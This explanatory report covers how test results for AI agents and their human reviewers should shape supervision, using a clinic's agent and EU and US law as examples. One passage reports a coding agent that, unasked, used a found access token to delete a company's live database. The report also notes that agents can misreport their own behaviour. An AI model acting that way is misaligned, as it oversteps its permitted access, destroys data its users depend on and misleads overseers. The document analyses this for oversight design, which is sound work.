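# How evaluation results should determine human oversight of AI agents that take actions

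## What it means for a human to oversee an AI agent

Human oversight of an AI agent consists of the arrangements that let people watch, check, correct or stop an AI system that takes actions. The need for it grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, as companies connected language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write, converse and plan) to mailboxes, calendars, databases and ordering systems. If a chatbot has the wrong information about a patient's allergies, it produces a wrong sentence that somebody may notice, whereas an agent with the same information may send the prescription. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

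An organisation that deploys an agent has to decide which of the agent's actions a person checks, who checks them, and whether the check happens before or after the action takes effect. Test results for both the agent and the people who check it are the natural evidence for these decisions.

### Agents, actions and autonomy

A primary-care clinic might use an agent that reads patient records, drafts messages, books visits, orders laboratory tests and renews medicines. Researchers have not settled what makes such a system an "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a plainer definition that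 is enough for questions of oversight: an agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions. A tool is software the agent can operate, such as the clinic's scheduling system or its line to the pharmacy. A program that suggests a dose for a doctor to type in has no such tool and is not an agent, but it would become one if the clinic connected it to the pharmacy.

An action is a single step that the agent takes through a tool. Some actions are much harder to undo than others. The clinic can move a wrongly booked visit with a phone call, but it can't unsend a message that told a patient the wrong result. It can therefore group similar actions with similar consequences into an action class, such as renewals of blood-pressure tablets at an unchanged dose, and test and supervise each class as a unit.

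An agent's capability is how well it performs, and its autonomy is how much it may do unasked. People often confuse the two. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a deliberate choice. In a clinic, an agent that picks the right antibiotic as often as a specialist may still need a signature every time, while a crude program can send appointment reminders unsupervised because the task is simple and well-bounded. A higher test score therefore gives an agent more autonomy only if somebody decides that the score justifies a new permission.

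They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency even if it runs unsupervised all day. The clinic can therefore limit an agent's autonomy by making it ask before acting, or limit its agency by not giving it access to the ordering system.

An agent has limited autonomy when it may carry out some classes of action without prior human approval, within stated bounds. The clinic might let its agent move any visit within the next 60 days but require approval for every new test order.

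*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight as the mechanisms through which humans monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system's behaviour. Approving an agent's actions is only one part of this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists the roles a person can have, from setting the goal to confirming a transaction to investigating an incident, each with different information and a different workload. If an agent asks for approval only after it has done something irreversible, the person has no control over that action. People can also do part of the work in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the person responsible writes down, before the agent starts, the rules it must follow and the conditions under which it must pass a case to a human.

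An evaluation measures how often something goes right, using cases where a qualified judge can tell whether it did. The clinic could give its agent 500 past renewal requests and compare the agent's decisions with those of a panel of pharmacists. It could also test the reviewers by placing known mistakes among real cases and counting how many they catch.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang sort agents into five levels according to the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels by running one request, for a research report, through all five with the same model and tools. The table illustrates the levels with the clinic's medicine renewals.

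| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and does the work, calling on the agent for help | A doctor handles the renewal and asks the agent for the latest kidney test |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any moment | The agent checks refill histories while the doctor reviews doses, and either can pick up the other's cases |
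| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and carries out the work | The agent works through the requests and asks the doctor which of two doses suits a frail patient |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and clears blockages | The agent renews routine medicines and stops for a signature on any drug the clinic has listed as risky |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent renews everything, and the doctor can only watch or shut it down |

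The levels are descriptive, and a higher level is not inherently better. Feng, McDonald and Zhang think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions where the agent works in a sealed environment or where human intervention makes the result worse. They also worry that at level 4, approvers may start to rubber-stamp requests, and an agent may fail to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to ask about.

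The scheme fits a clinic badly in two ways. It gives each agent one level, but the clinic will want to observe the reminders and approve the renewals, although the same agent does both. It also defines the user as whoever makes the initial request. When a patient asks for a refill, the patient is the user, but the person able to judge whether the refill is safe is a clinician. With coding agents, the user is usually also the overseer, and Mitchell and colleagues count that as a difficulty in itself because the same person is trying to get a job done and to police it. In health care, the overseer is often a third party whose time has to be paid for.

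### Approving everything

Suppose the clinic's agent takes 400 actions a day, and a clinician spends two minutes on each one to open the record, read what the agent proposes, and accept or reject it. Reviewing every action would take 800 minutes a day, which is one and two-thirds clinicians working eight hours without a break. If the clinic can spare one clinician for one hour a day, that clinician has nine seconds per action.

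Review also finds few errors for the time it takes, and fewer as the agent improves. If the agent gets 99% of its actions right, the 800 minutes contain four errors, so the reviewer reads for 200 minutes per error, provided they catch them all. At 99.9%, it takes 2,000 minutes, more than 33 hours, per error. The reviewer's attention suffers well before that point. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep approving prompts stop looking closely at what they approve. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also notes that excessive oversight removes the efficiency that motivated delegating, and that it can degrade the quality of review when requests come too often or under time pressure.

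People who work with agents every day seem to stop approving each step. Anthropic studied Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets these changes as users moving from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect sign of vigilance. In 17% of them the agent was merely slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone.

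The same study suggests that selective checking could work. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. At the 0.8% rate, about three of the clinic's 400 daily actions would be irreversible. The real number would surely be higher, because nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, while a clinic's day is full of messages, blood draws and tablets, which are harder to undo. The classifications also came from Anthropic's own model, which had no access to any review that customers carried out elsewhere. Still, three is so far below 400 that a clinic should count its irreversible actions before assuming that every action needs a signature.

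### Approving nothing

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. According to the founder, Jer Crane, as reported in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem on its own initiative. It found an access token on the user's machine and sent one command to Railway, which hosted the data, and the database was deleted within nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and that some could not find records for people who had arrived to collect their cars.

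*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own explanation by Abdelwahab, reports that the token gave access to everything in the account, far more than the job required. The interface the agent used carried out deletions immediately, with no undo, whereas Railway's dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours. Railway recovered the data and now delays deletions through either route by 48 hours.

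One incident cannot show how often such failures happen, and Crane and Railway each had an interest in how the story came out, though their accounts agree on the main steps. The agent's written "confession" that it had guessed and had not checked is weak evidence about causes, since agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. The case does show that good average performance does not limit the damage a single unreviewed action can do. A person who saw a request to delete the live database during a routine test would very likely have refused it within seconds. Railway responded by adding a delay rather than an approver, so that a person who looks afterwards can still save the data. A clinic could similarly hold renewals for some hours before the pharmacy fills them.

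### What people who build and use health agents report

In late 2025, health care was close to the end of the range where a human approves everything. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025 who develop medical AI systems, fit them into hospital routines, or use them at work. Nearly all said that current systems need ongoing human oversight, above all for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One researcher in clinical AI called the systems "0% autonomous". Besides accuracy, one reason for oversight is that clinicians remain liable for what happens to the patient. Another, given by a company founder, is that society has no framework for letting something that is sometimes wrong operate in a high-stakes setting.

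Full approval can save time when checking the work is much quicker than doing it. One participant described an assistant that helps clinicians program deep brain stimulators, implanted devices that deliver current to the brain. It cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five per patient, even though the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. A two-minute check saves no time on a routine booking, which takes a receptionist about two minutes anyway.

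The participants were less satisfied with how these systems are tested. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an earlier review, by much the same team, which found that 83% of evaluations of agents measured technical correctness, 30% looked at human-centred factors and 5% at behaviour over time. One interviewee gave the example of ordering a wheelchair, which involves nurses, doctors and administrators, as well as insurance checks, equipment stocks and discharge plans. An agent could get full marks on a test of filling in the form without doing most of this work.

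A case from England shows what such tests can miss on the patient's side. Digital Trends' *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* reports that an AI receptionist at a general practice in South Yorkshire repeatedly failed to understand a 71-year-old woman with speech affected by a stroke. She could not book a visit and eventually registered with another practice. The surgery has since withdrawn the system. Its maker says callers could ask for a human at any time, but that helps only callers who know they can ask and can make themselves understood. Reviewing the agent's completed actions would not have revealed this failure, because the agent never completed a booking for her.

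The interview study is limited by its sample, which came mostly from academic medical centres, technology companies and research institutions. It included few frontline clinicians with little exposure to AI, and patients, administrators and regulators had little representation. Participants described their experience, and nobody observed them at work. The interviews also ended just before Utah began letting an AI system renew prescriptions in January 2026, so the "0% autonomous" figure is out of date. The criticism of testing still applies. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that a score of 95% on autonomous diagnosis is weak evidence about a system that will always work under a clinician, so the test has to include the clinician.

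### From test results to a division of work

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose a procedure called assisted evaluation, which does include a person. The tester sets a pass mark, the share of tasks that must be completed correctly. The agent first attempts the tasks alone, and if it reaches the mark it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a standby user starts by approving or rejecting its actions, then advises it, then shares the work, until the two together reach the mark. The least involvement needed to reach the mark determines the level. For example, if the clinic requires 98% on renewals, and the agent scores 94% alone and 98.5% with a doctor signing off, the doctor's role is approver.

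The procedure tests a doctor who is fresh and knows that someone is watching, but a doctor at work may be on the three-hundredth approval of the day. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore recommends measuring what the overseer detects, how well the overseer intervenes, and how much time and mental effort this takes. A single pass mark also doesn't distinguish a misbooked visit from a dangerous dose. The clinic has to decide who should check what, and when, with limited reviewing time, several kinds of action that can go wrong in different ways, and measurements of uneven quality for both the agent and the staff.

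## Sorting the agent's actions and choosing how each is supervised

The clinic can start by listing every action its agent could take through its tools. The 400 daily actions probably fall into about a dozen classes, and the clinic should rate the danger of each class before choosing how to supervise it. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development and clinical trials, also rates the risk of a use before counting any safeguards, and it treats human review as a safeguard that itself needs validation. If the clinic rates dose changes as low-risk "because a doctor signs them", it assumes that the doctor catches the errors, and the low rating removes its reason to test that assumption.

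### Four questions about each action

The clinic should judge how bad an error is by the worst plausible case, since the average error is a poor guide. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into four risk tiers by the highest plausible harm in their intended work. Errors cause administrative trouble in the lowest tier, misinform patients in the second, influence a clinician's decision in the third, and harm a patient directly or quickly in the highest. Moving a yearly check-up is an administrative matter, but a three-week delay to a visit booked for chest pain could kill the patient. Urgent visits should therefore be a separate class.

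**Can the clinic undo it?** *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully undoing an agent's action. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever acts must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. Suppose the agent deletes a penicillin allergy from a patient's record by mistake. The record system keeps the old entry, but if a doctor has prescribed amoxicillin in the meantime, restoring the entry doesn't recall the tablets. Restoring can also do damage. In the paper's file experiments, restoring a saved copy erased changes that someone else had made after the agent's edit.

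People disagree about these ratings more than one might expect. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 software tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, with an AI system proposing most of the answers. Of the 148 tools Sufi rated, 75 matched the draft and 67 went into a less reversible class. The results are weak evidence about accuracy because there was only one reviewer and the sample over-represented the rare classes. Part of the disagreement was about whether to assume that an outsider had noticed the change, which a clinic's staff would also have to decide.

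**Does the error show before it does harm?** In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) link agents' success in software to how quickly errors surface there. They think agents struggle most where nobody can check the result immediately, as in law, where checking takes a qualified practitioner. Much of a clinic's work is also hard to check immediately. A patient booked for the wrong day will probably phone, but a patient on too low a dose of a blood-pressure drug may feel well.

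**How much time does a reviewer have?** The reviewer has from the agent's proposal until nobody can stop the action, but waiting can cause harm. A prescription renewal can wait until tomorrow if the patient has ten days of tablets left, but not if the patient runs out of insulin tonight.

The table applies the questions to eight of the clinic's action classes. The last column is a starting point for an agent with little track record.

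| Action class | Worst plausible error | Can the clinic undo it? | Does it show in time? | Time for a reviewer | Supervision and reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book or move a routine visit | Patient comes on the wrong day | Yes, by phone | Usually | Days | Sampled audit by a clerk |
| Send the evening's reminders | Hundreds of patients get a wrong date | Partly, with a second message | Yes, once patients phone | Minutes, while the batch runs | Live monitoring by a clerk |
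| Draft a reply to a patient | A nurse sends a wrong answer | Yes, until somebody sends it | Only if the nurse reads closely | Hours | Draft only, with a nurse sending |
| Order a routine blood test | Wrong test, or a needless needle | Yes, until the blood draw | Often, on the day's list | Hours to days | Review after the action by a nurse |
| Tell a patient a test result | Patient hears that an abnormal result is normal | No | Rarely | Hours | Review before the action by a nurse, or a physician if abnormal |
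| Change an allergy entry | A later prescription causes a severe reaction | Only if nobody has acted on it | Rarely | Until the next prescription | Review before the action by a nurse |
| Renew a medicine at the same dose | Patient stays on a drug that has become harmful | Until the pharmacy dispenses it | Rarely | Hours | Review before the action by a pharmacist |
| Change a dose | Overdose, or an uncontrolled disease | No, once the patient takes it | Often too late | Hours, or minutes if urgent | Review before the action by a physician |

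A suitable reviewer can recognise the agent's error and has the authority to stop it. A clerk can spot a double booking as well as a doctor can, and costs less, but can't judge a dose. Pharmacists know drug interactions and the right doses for patients with failing kidneys, so they are well suited to reviewing prescription renewals. Nurses can check messages and test orders against what the patient reported. Decisions that depend on the diagnosis, such as raising a dose, should go to a physician or another clinician with the relevant prescribing authority. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by the consequences of their errors, does not count a review as human oversight if the reviewer cannot block or reverse the action.

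### Seven forms of supervision

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that organisations combine several kinds of oversight and adjust them to the risk and reversibility of each action. The clinic has seven kinds to choose from.

With **draft only**, the agent prepares the work and a person carries it out. Nothing happens unless someone acts on the draft, so this is the safest arrangement for an untested agent, but it also saves the least labour. The person catches visible errors but easily misses omissions, for example when a reply about a refill leaves out the patient's high potassium result from last week.

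**Review before the action** is the only form of supervision that lets a human stop every irreversible error in a class of actions. Someone has to read each proposed action, which delays it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests reducing the delay by holding only the steps that depend on the pending approval, so that the agent can still book the follow-up visit while a renewal waits. Reviewers may also start approving actions without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. The company takes this as a sign of habit, although most of the requests are probably harmless.

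A weaker form of review has a time limit. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), which concerns agents for chronic disease, lets a moderate-risk action go ahead if the clinician hasn't responded within a set window, but doesn't apply this default to riskier actions. When clinicians are too busy to respond, actions go ahead unreviewed, so a clinic that uses this default should count every lapsed window as an unreviewed action.

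**Review after the action** takes as much reading time as approval beforehand, but nobody has to wait for it, and a nurse can go through the day's test orders in one sitting. It works when the review happens before a mistake can cause harm. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, it is not enough on its own for irreversible actions, such as emails to outsiders, if the remaining risk to health, safety or rights is unacceptable.

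A **sampled audit** takes little staff time but catches few individual errors. If a clerk checks a random 100 of 1,000 bookings at two minutes each, the audit takes three hours and 20 minutes and covers about a tenth of the errors. The clinic can use the results to estimate the error rate and notice if it rises. Audits often miss rare errors. If 0.5% of actions are wrong, a sample of 100 contains no errors about 61% of the time.

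**Live monitoring with power to stop** suits actions that go wrong in bulk. A clerk who sees 40 reminders go out with the same wrong date can halt the other 260. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which held a workshop on autonomous care in November 2025, describes a related arrangement for blood-pressure drugs. The AI system instructs patients to change their dose under an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only when a reading crosses a safety threshold. Monitoring requires a person or an alarm on duty the whole time. It fails when an action finishes before anyone can stop it, as with the PocketOS deletion, and when each wrong action looks normal on its own.

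With **escalation**, the agent or a rule passes only the doubtful cases to a reviewer, whose time then goes where it is most likely to matter. The basic weakness is that unflagged errors, such as the agent's confident mistakes, go through unreviewed. Flagging more cases brings back approval fatigue, however. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this fatigue as a limited budget of attention that every escalation draws on.

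Fixed rules can settle some actions without human review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows listed low-risk actions, and sends everything else to a person. Waghmare and Sufi's software similarly treats any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

**Review by a second AI system** covers every action within seconds and doesn't tire. Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code after tests in which it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. In the company's controlled study, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands that researchers hid among routine requests, while the automated reviewer caught 89%. Anthropic sells the product, and approving a programming agent's commands differs from checking prescription renewals, but the gap is too large for a clinic to assume that a pharmacist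 would catch more errors than an automated reviewer.

A second system can miss the same errors as the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when two models come from the same family, the share of errors both miss is close to the share either misses alone. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the findings of reviewers that were the same model overlapped by 52.2%, so another pass adds some findings but repeats many. The reviewer also needs an independent source to check against. If it reads only the agent's summary of the record, it can't notice a laboratory result that the summary leaves out.

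### The number of errors that get through

Three numbers link evaluation to supervision:

errors reaching a patient = number of actions × error rate × share not caught

The error rate and the detection rate come from testing the agent and the reviewers, respectively. The detection rate is the share of the agent's errors that the reviewers catch in time to prevent the harm. The share not caught is 1 minus the detection rate.

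If an agent makes 1,000 bookings with a 2% error rate and no review, an average of 20 errors get through (1,000 × 0.02), all of them reversible. If it makes 1,000 dose changes with a 0.5% error rate and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, an average of 1 error gets through (1,000 × 0.005 × 0.2), but it may be irreversible. In about 37% of such batches of dose changes no error gets through, and in about 26% two or more do.

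Reviewing either batch at two minutes per action would take about 33 hours. If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors in each, that means 16 errors among the bookings and four among the dose changes. The clinic should clearly review the dose changes, even though reviewing the bookings would catch more errors. It therefore has to apply the formula to each class separately and set a tolerance for each, perhaps 20 misbooked visits per thousand but far less than one wrong dose per thousand.

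The share of errors missed depends on the form of supervision. If a clerk audits 10% of the bookings and spots 80% of the errors in the sample, the audit catches 8% of all booking errors, and 18.4 of the 20 remain. With escalation, if the flagged dose changes contain 60% of the errors and the physician catches 80% of those, 48% of all dose-change errors are caught, and 2.6 of the five remain.

Suppose instead that a second AI system checks the dose changes before the physician does, and each catches 80% of the errors. If they miss errors independently, 0.2 errors per thousand remain, but if they miss the same ones, the number stays close to 1. A clinic can't tell which is true until it has tested the two together.

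Raising the physician's detection rate from 80% to 90% halves the share of errors that go uncaught, so it has the same effect on the result as halving the agent's error rate. The formula leaves out harm from delays and correct actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. It also leaves out actions the agent should have taken but didn't, such as the booking that the South Yorkshire receptionist never completed.

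### Autonomy levels and delegation criteria

Xu and colleagues offer a ready-made scale of four levels, with the least oversight they consider acceptable at each.

| Level | What the agent may do | Main controls | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, suggest only | Recommend, summarise and explain | A human stays responsible, and the system shows its uncertainty and evidence | Summarises a refill history |
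| A1, draft for sign-off | Prepare drafts that take effect only after approval | Explicit sign-off, and a clear line between drafts and approved text | Drafts a reply to a patient |
| A2, execute with gates | Take bounded actions through tools | Narrow access, rule checks, human authorisation for high-risk steps, and rollback where feasible | Books visits, but stops for approval before a renewal |
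| A3, autonomous execution | Complete multi-step tasks without approval of each step | Predefined tasks, real-time supervision with an immediate stop, full logs and incident reports | Takes a refill request through to the pharmacy |

Xu and colleagues found no deployment at A3 among the 223 studies they reviewed. This is weak evidence about what is feasible, because their search ended in October 2025, before the Utah pilots, and only 12 of the studies were pilots or prospective studies in live care. They also pair A3 only with the two highest risk tiers, which leaves out low-risk administrative work such as sending reminders, where a clinic would most sensibly begin. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* fills part of this gap. Its list of tasks an agent may do automatically within the institution's limits includes watching laboratory values and spotting missing tests.

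Each level on the A0 to A3 scale covers a whole kind of work. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the cases within one task among three routes: the AI tool decides alone, the clinician decides alone, or the clinician sees the tool's prediction and then decides. The A0 to A3 scale has no equivalent of the clinician-only route, since the agent contributes something at every level. That route matters because a wrong suggestion can mislead a clinician who would have done better without it.

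Six factors determine the route. The team begins with the type of task, because this division suits reading images better than intensive care, where a patient's condition can change quickly. It also defines exactly which inputs, outputs and patients the tool covers. Then it considers the other five factors together: the patient's clinical context, how critical the decision is, the tool's confidence score, the tool's known weaknesses, and the clinicians' known weaknesses.

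Jia and colleagues describe how to supervise COBIx, a tool that sorts slides of large-bowel biopsies into normal and four kinds of abnormal. About 30–40% of these biopsies are normal, so automatic reports could save pathologists a lot of reading. Slides go to a pathologist if they are of poor quality, show the wrong tissue, or come from transplant patients who may have graft-versus-host disease, which the tool hasn't learned to recognise. If the tool is confident that a slide is abnormal, a pathologist reviews it with the prediction in view. If it isn't confident either way, the pathologist reads the slide and can ask for the prediction. If it is confident that a slide is normal, it could issue the report alone, provided that the endoscopy, the camera examination at which the biopsy was taken, also looked normal. If the endoscopy looked abnormal, a pathologist reviews the slide.

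The endoscopy check is the part most worth copying, because the endoscopy report is evidence the tool did not produce. The clinic's agent could similarly renew a medicine without human approval only when the pharmacy's dispensing record agrees with the agent's reading of the chart. However, the workflow is a proposal, with no results for how many errors it would let through. Two of its designers co-founded the company Histofy, and a third has worked there.

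Jia and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks. Normal slides are the quickest to read, so removing a third of the cases removes much less than a third of the work. Trainees would also see fewer normal slides and could lose their sense of how common they are.

### When cases in one class differ

The action table treats every renewal alike, but renewing a blood-pressure tablet is routine for a healthy 45-year-old and risky for an 80-year-old with failing kidneys. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US prescribers about AI that prescribes without a clinician's sign-off. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported it in patients without complex conditions and 14% in complex patients. For new prescriptions and high-risk refills, support was 5% or less. The respondents were recruited through email lists and their opinions don't measure risk, but the results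 suggest that a single class for renewals is too coarse.

The clinic can split the class by facts it already has, such as age, kidney function and the number of other medicines. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that coarse classes block safe actions and very fine ones are hard to maintain. Each new class also needs its own test. If the clinic divides its 500 past renewal requests among ten classes, each has 50, and even if the agent gets all 50 right, its true error rate for that class could still be nearly 6%.

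It is more practical to keep a few classes and let the details of a case increase its supervision but never reduce it. A renewal in a class that normally gets a sampled audit would go to the pharmacist if the last kidney test was abnormal, but a high confidence score would never exempt a dose change from review. This rule causes some unnecessary reviews, but it works only in one direction because AI models tend to be overconfident, as LaRocco and colleagues and Jia and colleagues point out.

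Some dangers come from a combination of actions. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, who is travelling when a test is due. The agent reschedules the test, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was in range, and closes the task. Each step may be defensible, but closing the task can remove the only reminder, so nobody notices if the test never happens. Classifying each action separately would not catch this, since a reviewer could approve all four.

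Liu and Liu propose a ledger of everything that still has to happen for a patient, with a deadline and a responsible person for each item. The agent cannot close the ledger by itself. People would then focus their review on the points where the chance to correct the patient's care is shrinking. Liu and Liu have not tested the scheme, but a simple version would take the clinic little effort. A nurse who works through a list of overdue tests each morning would find the travelling patient, even if all of the agent's steps were in classes that nobody reviews.

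## What the law requires of humans whatever the results show

Good test results can reduce supervision only as far as the law allows. If the clinic's agent decided 2,000 past renewals without a mistake, that would be a strong argument for replacing a person's approval with a sampled audit. But if the law requires a qualified person to authorise each renewal, relying on the audit alone is illegal whatever the agent's score. The clinic should therefore find the legal minimum for each action class before it pays for tests, then use the results to choose among the arrangements the law permits. An agent that reschedules visits faces few legal obstacles, while one that prescribes faces several, which differ between Europe and the United States.

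### The European AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Software that decides on treatment usually falls in this group. The Act's Annex III adds other high-risk uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. An agent that only books visits is probably in neither group. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's classification because it doesn't alter the system's purpose.

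Article 14 governs the provider, the company that develops the system. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets people "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. It sets no success rate for the overseers, but lists what the design must enable them to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
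- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state

The reviewer of the clinic's renewals would need to see the kidney test behind the agent's decision, be able to reject the renewal, and be able to stop the agent without leaving half-sent prescriptions at the pharmacy.

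Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so reviewing some classes of action afterwards could be enough. The article requires a check of each case only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Since lawmakers required case-by-case approval for biometric identification, they evidently chose not to require it for medicine.

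The word "effectively" is harder to apply. A provider might try to satisfy the point about automation bias with a warning on the screen, but a pharmacist can be aware of the bias and still miss the error. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that a checklist is simple but may pass oversight that doesn't work, while testing whether overseers succeed is expensive and depends on the setting. The clinic should still measure its reviewers' detection rate, because a pharmacist who has every control on the list but catches one error in ten is not overseeing the agent effectively in any useful sense.

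The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, here the clinic, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The clinic must also monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, report serious incidents immediately, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A clerk who can see a dose change but can't stop it lacks the required authority. The support requirement is vaguer, but a clinic that gives its reviewer nine seconds per action would have trouble claiming to meet it.

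Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could launch a renewal agent in July 2028 and keep selling the same design to private clinics without meeting Article 14. Agents built on language models may soon lose the exemption if changing the model counts as a significant design change.

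The same regulation may also move part of the oversight duty into medical-device law. It requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that certain AI Act duties can be limited. Those duties include Article 14 but not Article 26, so the clinic's own obligations would remain. For now, the AI Act's requirements apply directly to medical devices, as Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices, points out. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) describes it as regrettable that lawmakers did not move devices out of the Act's direct reach, as they did machinery.

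A Commission proposal of December 2025 would also make device law the primary framework for medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing overlapping requirements, but asked that health institutions have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices (Calea Europeană, *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*). The full Parliament was expected to vote later that month, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). European clinics can't yet know which law will contain their oversight duties in 2028.

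Until then, older law sets the minimum. The EU's medicines directive defines a prescription as one issued by a qualified professional, and each country decides which professions qualify. EU data-protection law also gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made by a machine alone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Prescribing law would therefore constrain a European clinic that wants its agent to renew prescriptions unaided well before Article 14 would.

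### When software is a medical device in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 14. Human review matters there mainly because it helps decide whether software is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software, including appointment scheduling and certain tools that support clinicians' decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) list the four conditions a decision-support tool must meet to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about the patient or from other sources, and it must support or give recommendations to a health professional. The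 professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

An agent that suggests a renewal to a doctor and shows its reasons could meet all four conditions. An agent that sends the renewal itself fails the last two, because no professional receives a recommendation or reviews its basis. On the ordinary reading of the statute, that makes it a device, and its maker would typically need FDA authorisation before marketing it. Software that advises patients or caregivers directly is generally a device too, according to CITI Program, a research-training organisation.

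The FDA revised its interpretation of the four conditions on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from 2022. The main relaxation is that the FDA now intends not to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation instead of several options, where only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA doesn't define this phrase. The guidance gives little help with agents. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) observe in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that it doesn't specifically mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as promoting innovation in AI, and that the agency issued it without public comment. The guidance also isn't binding, as Greenberg Traurig explains in *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. It only describes how the agency currently reads the statute, which does bind the clinic's supplier.

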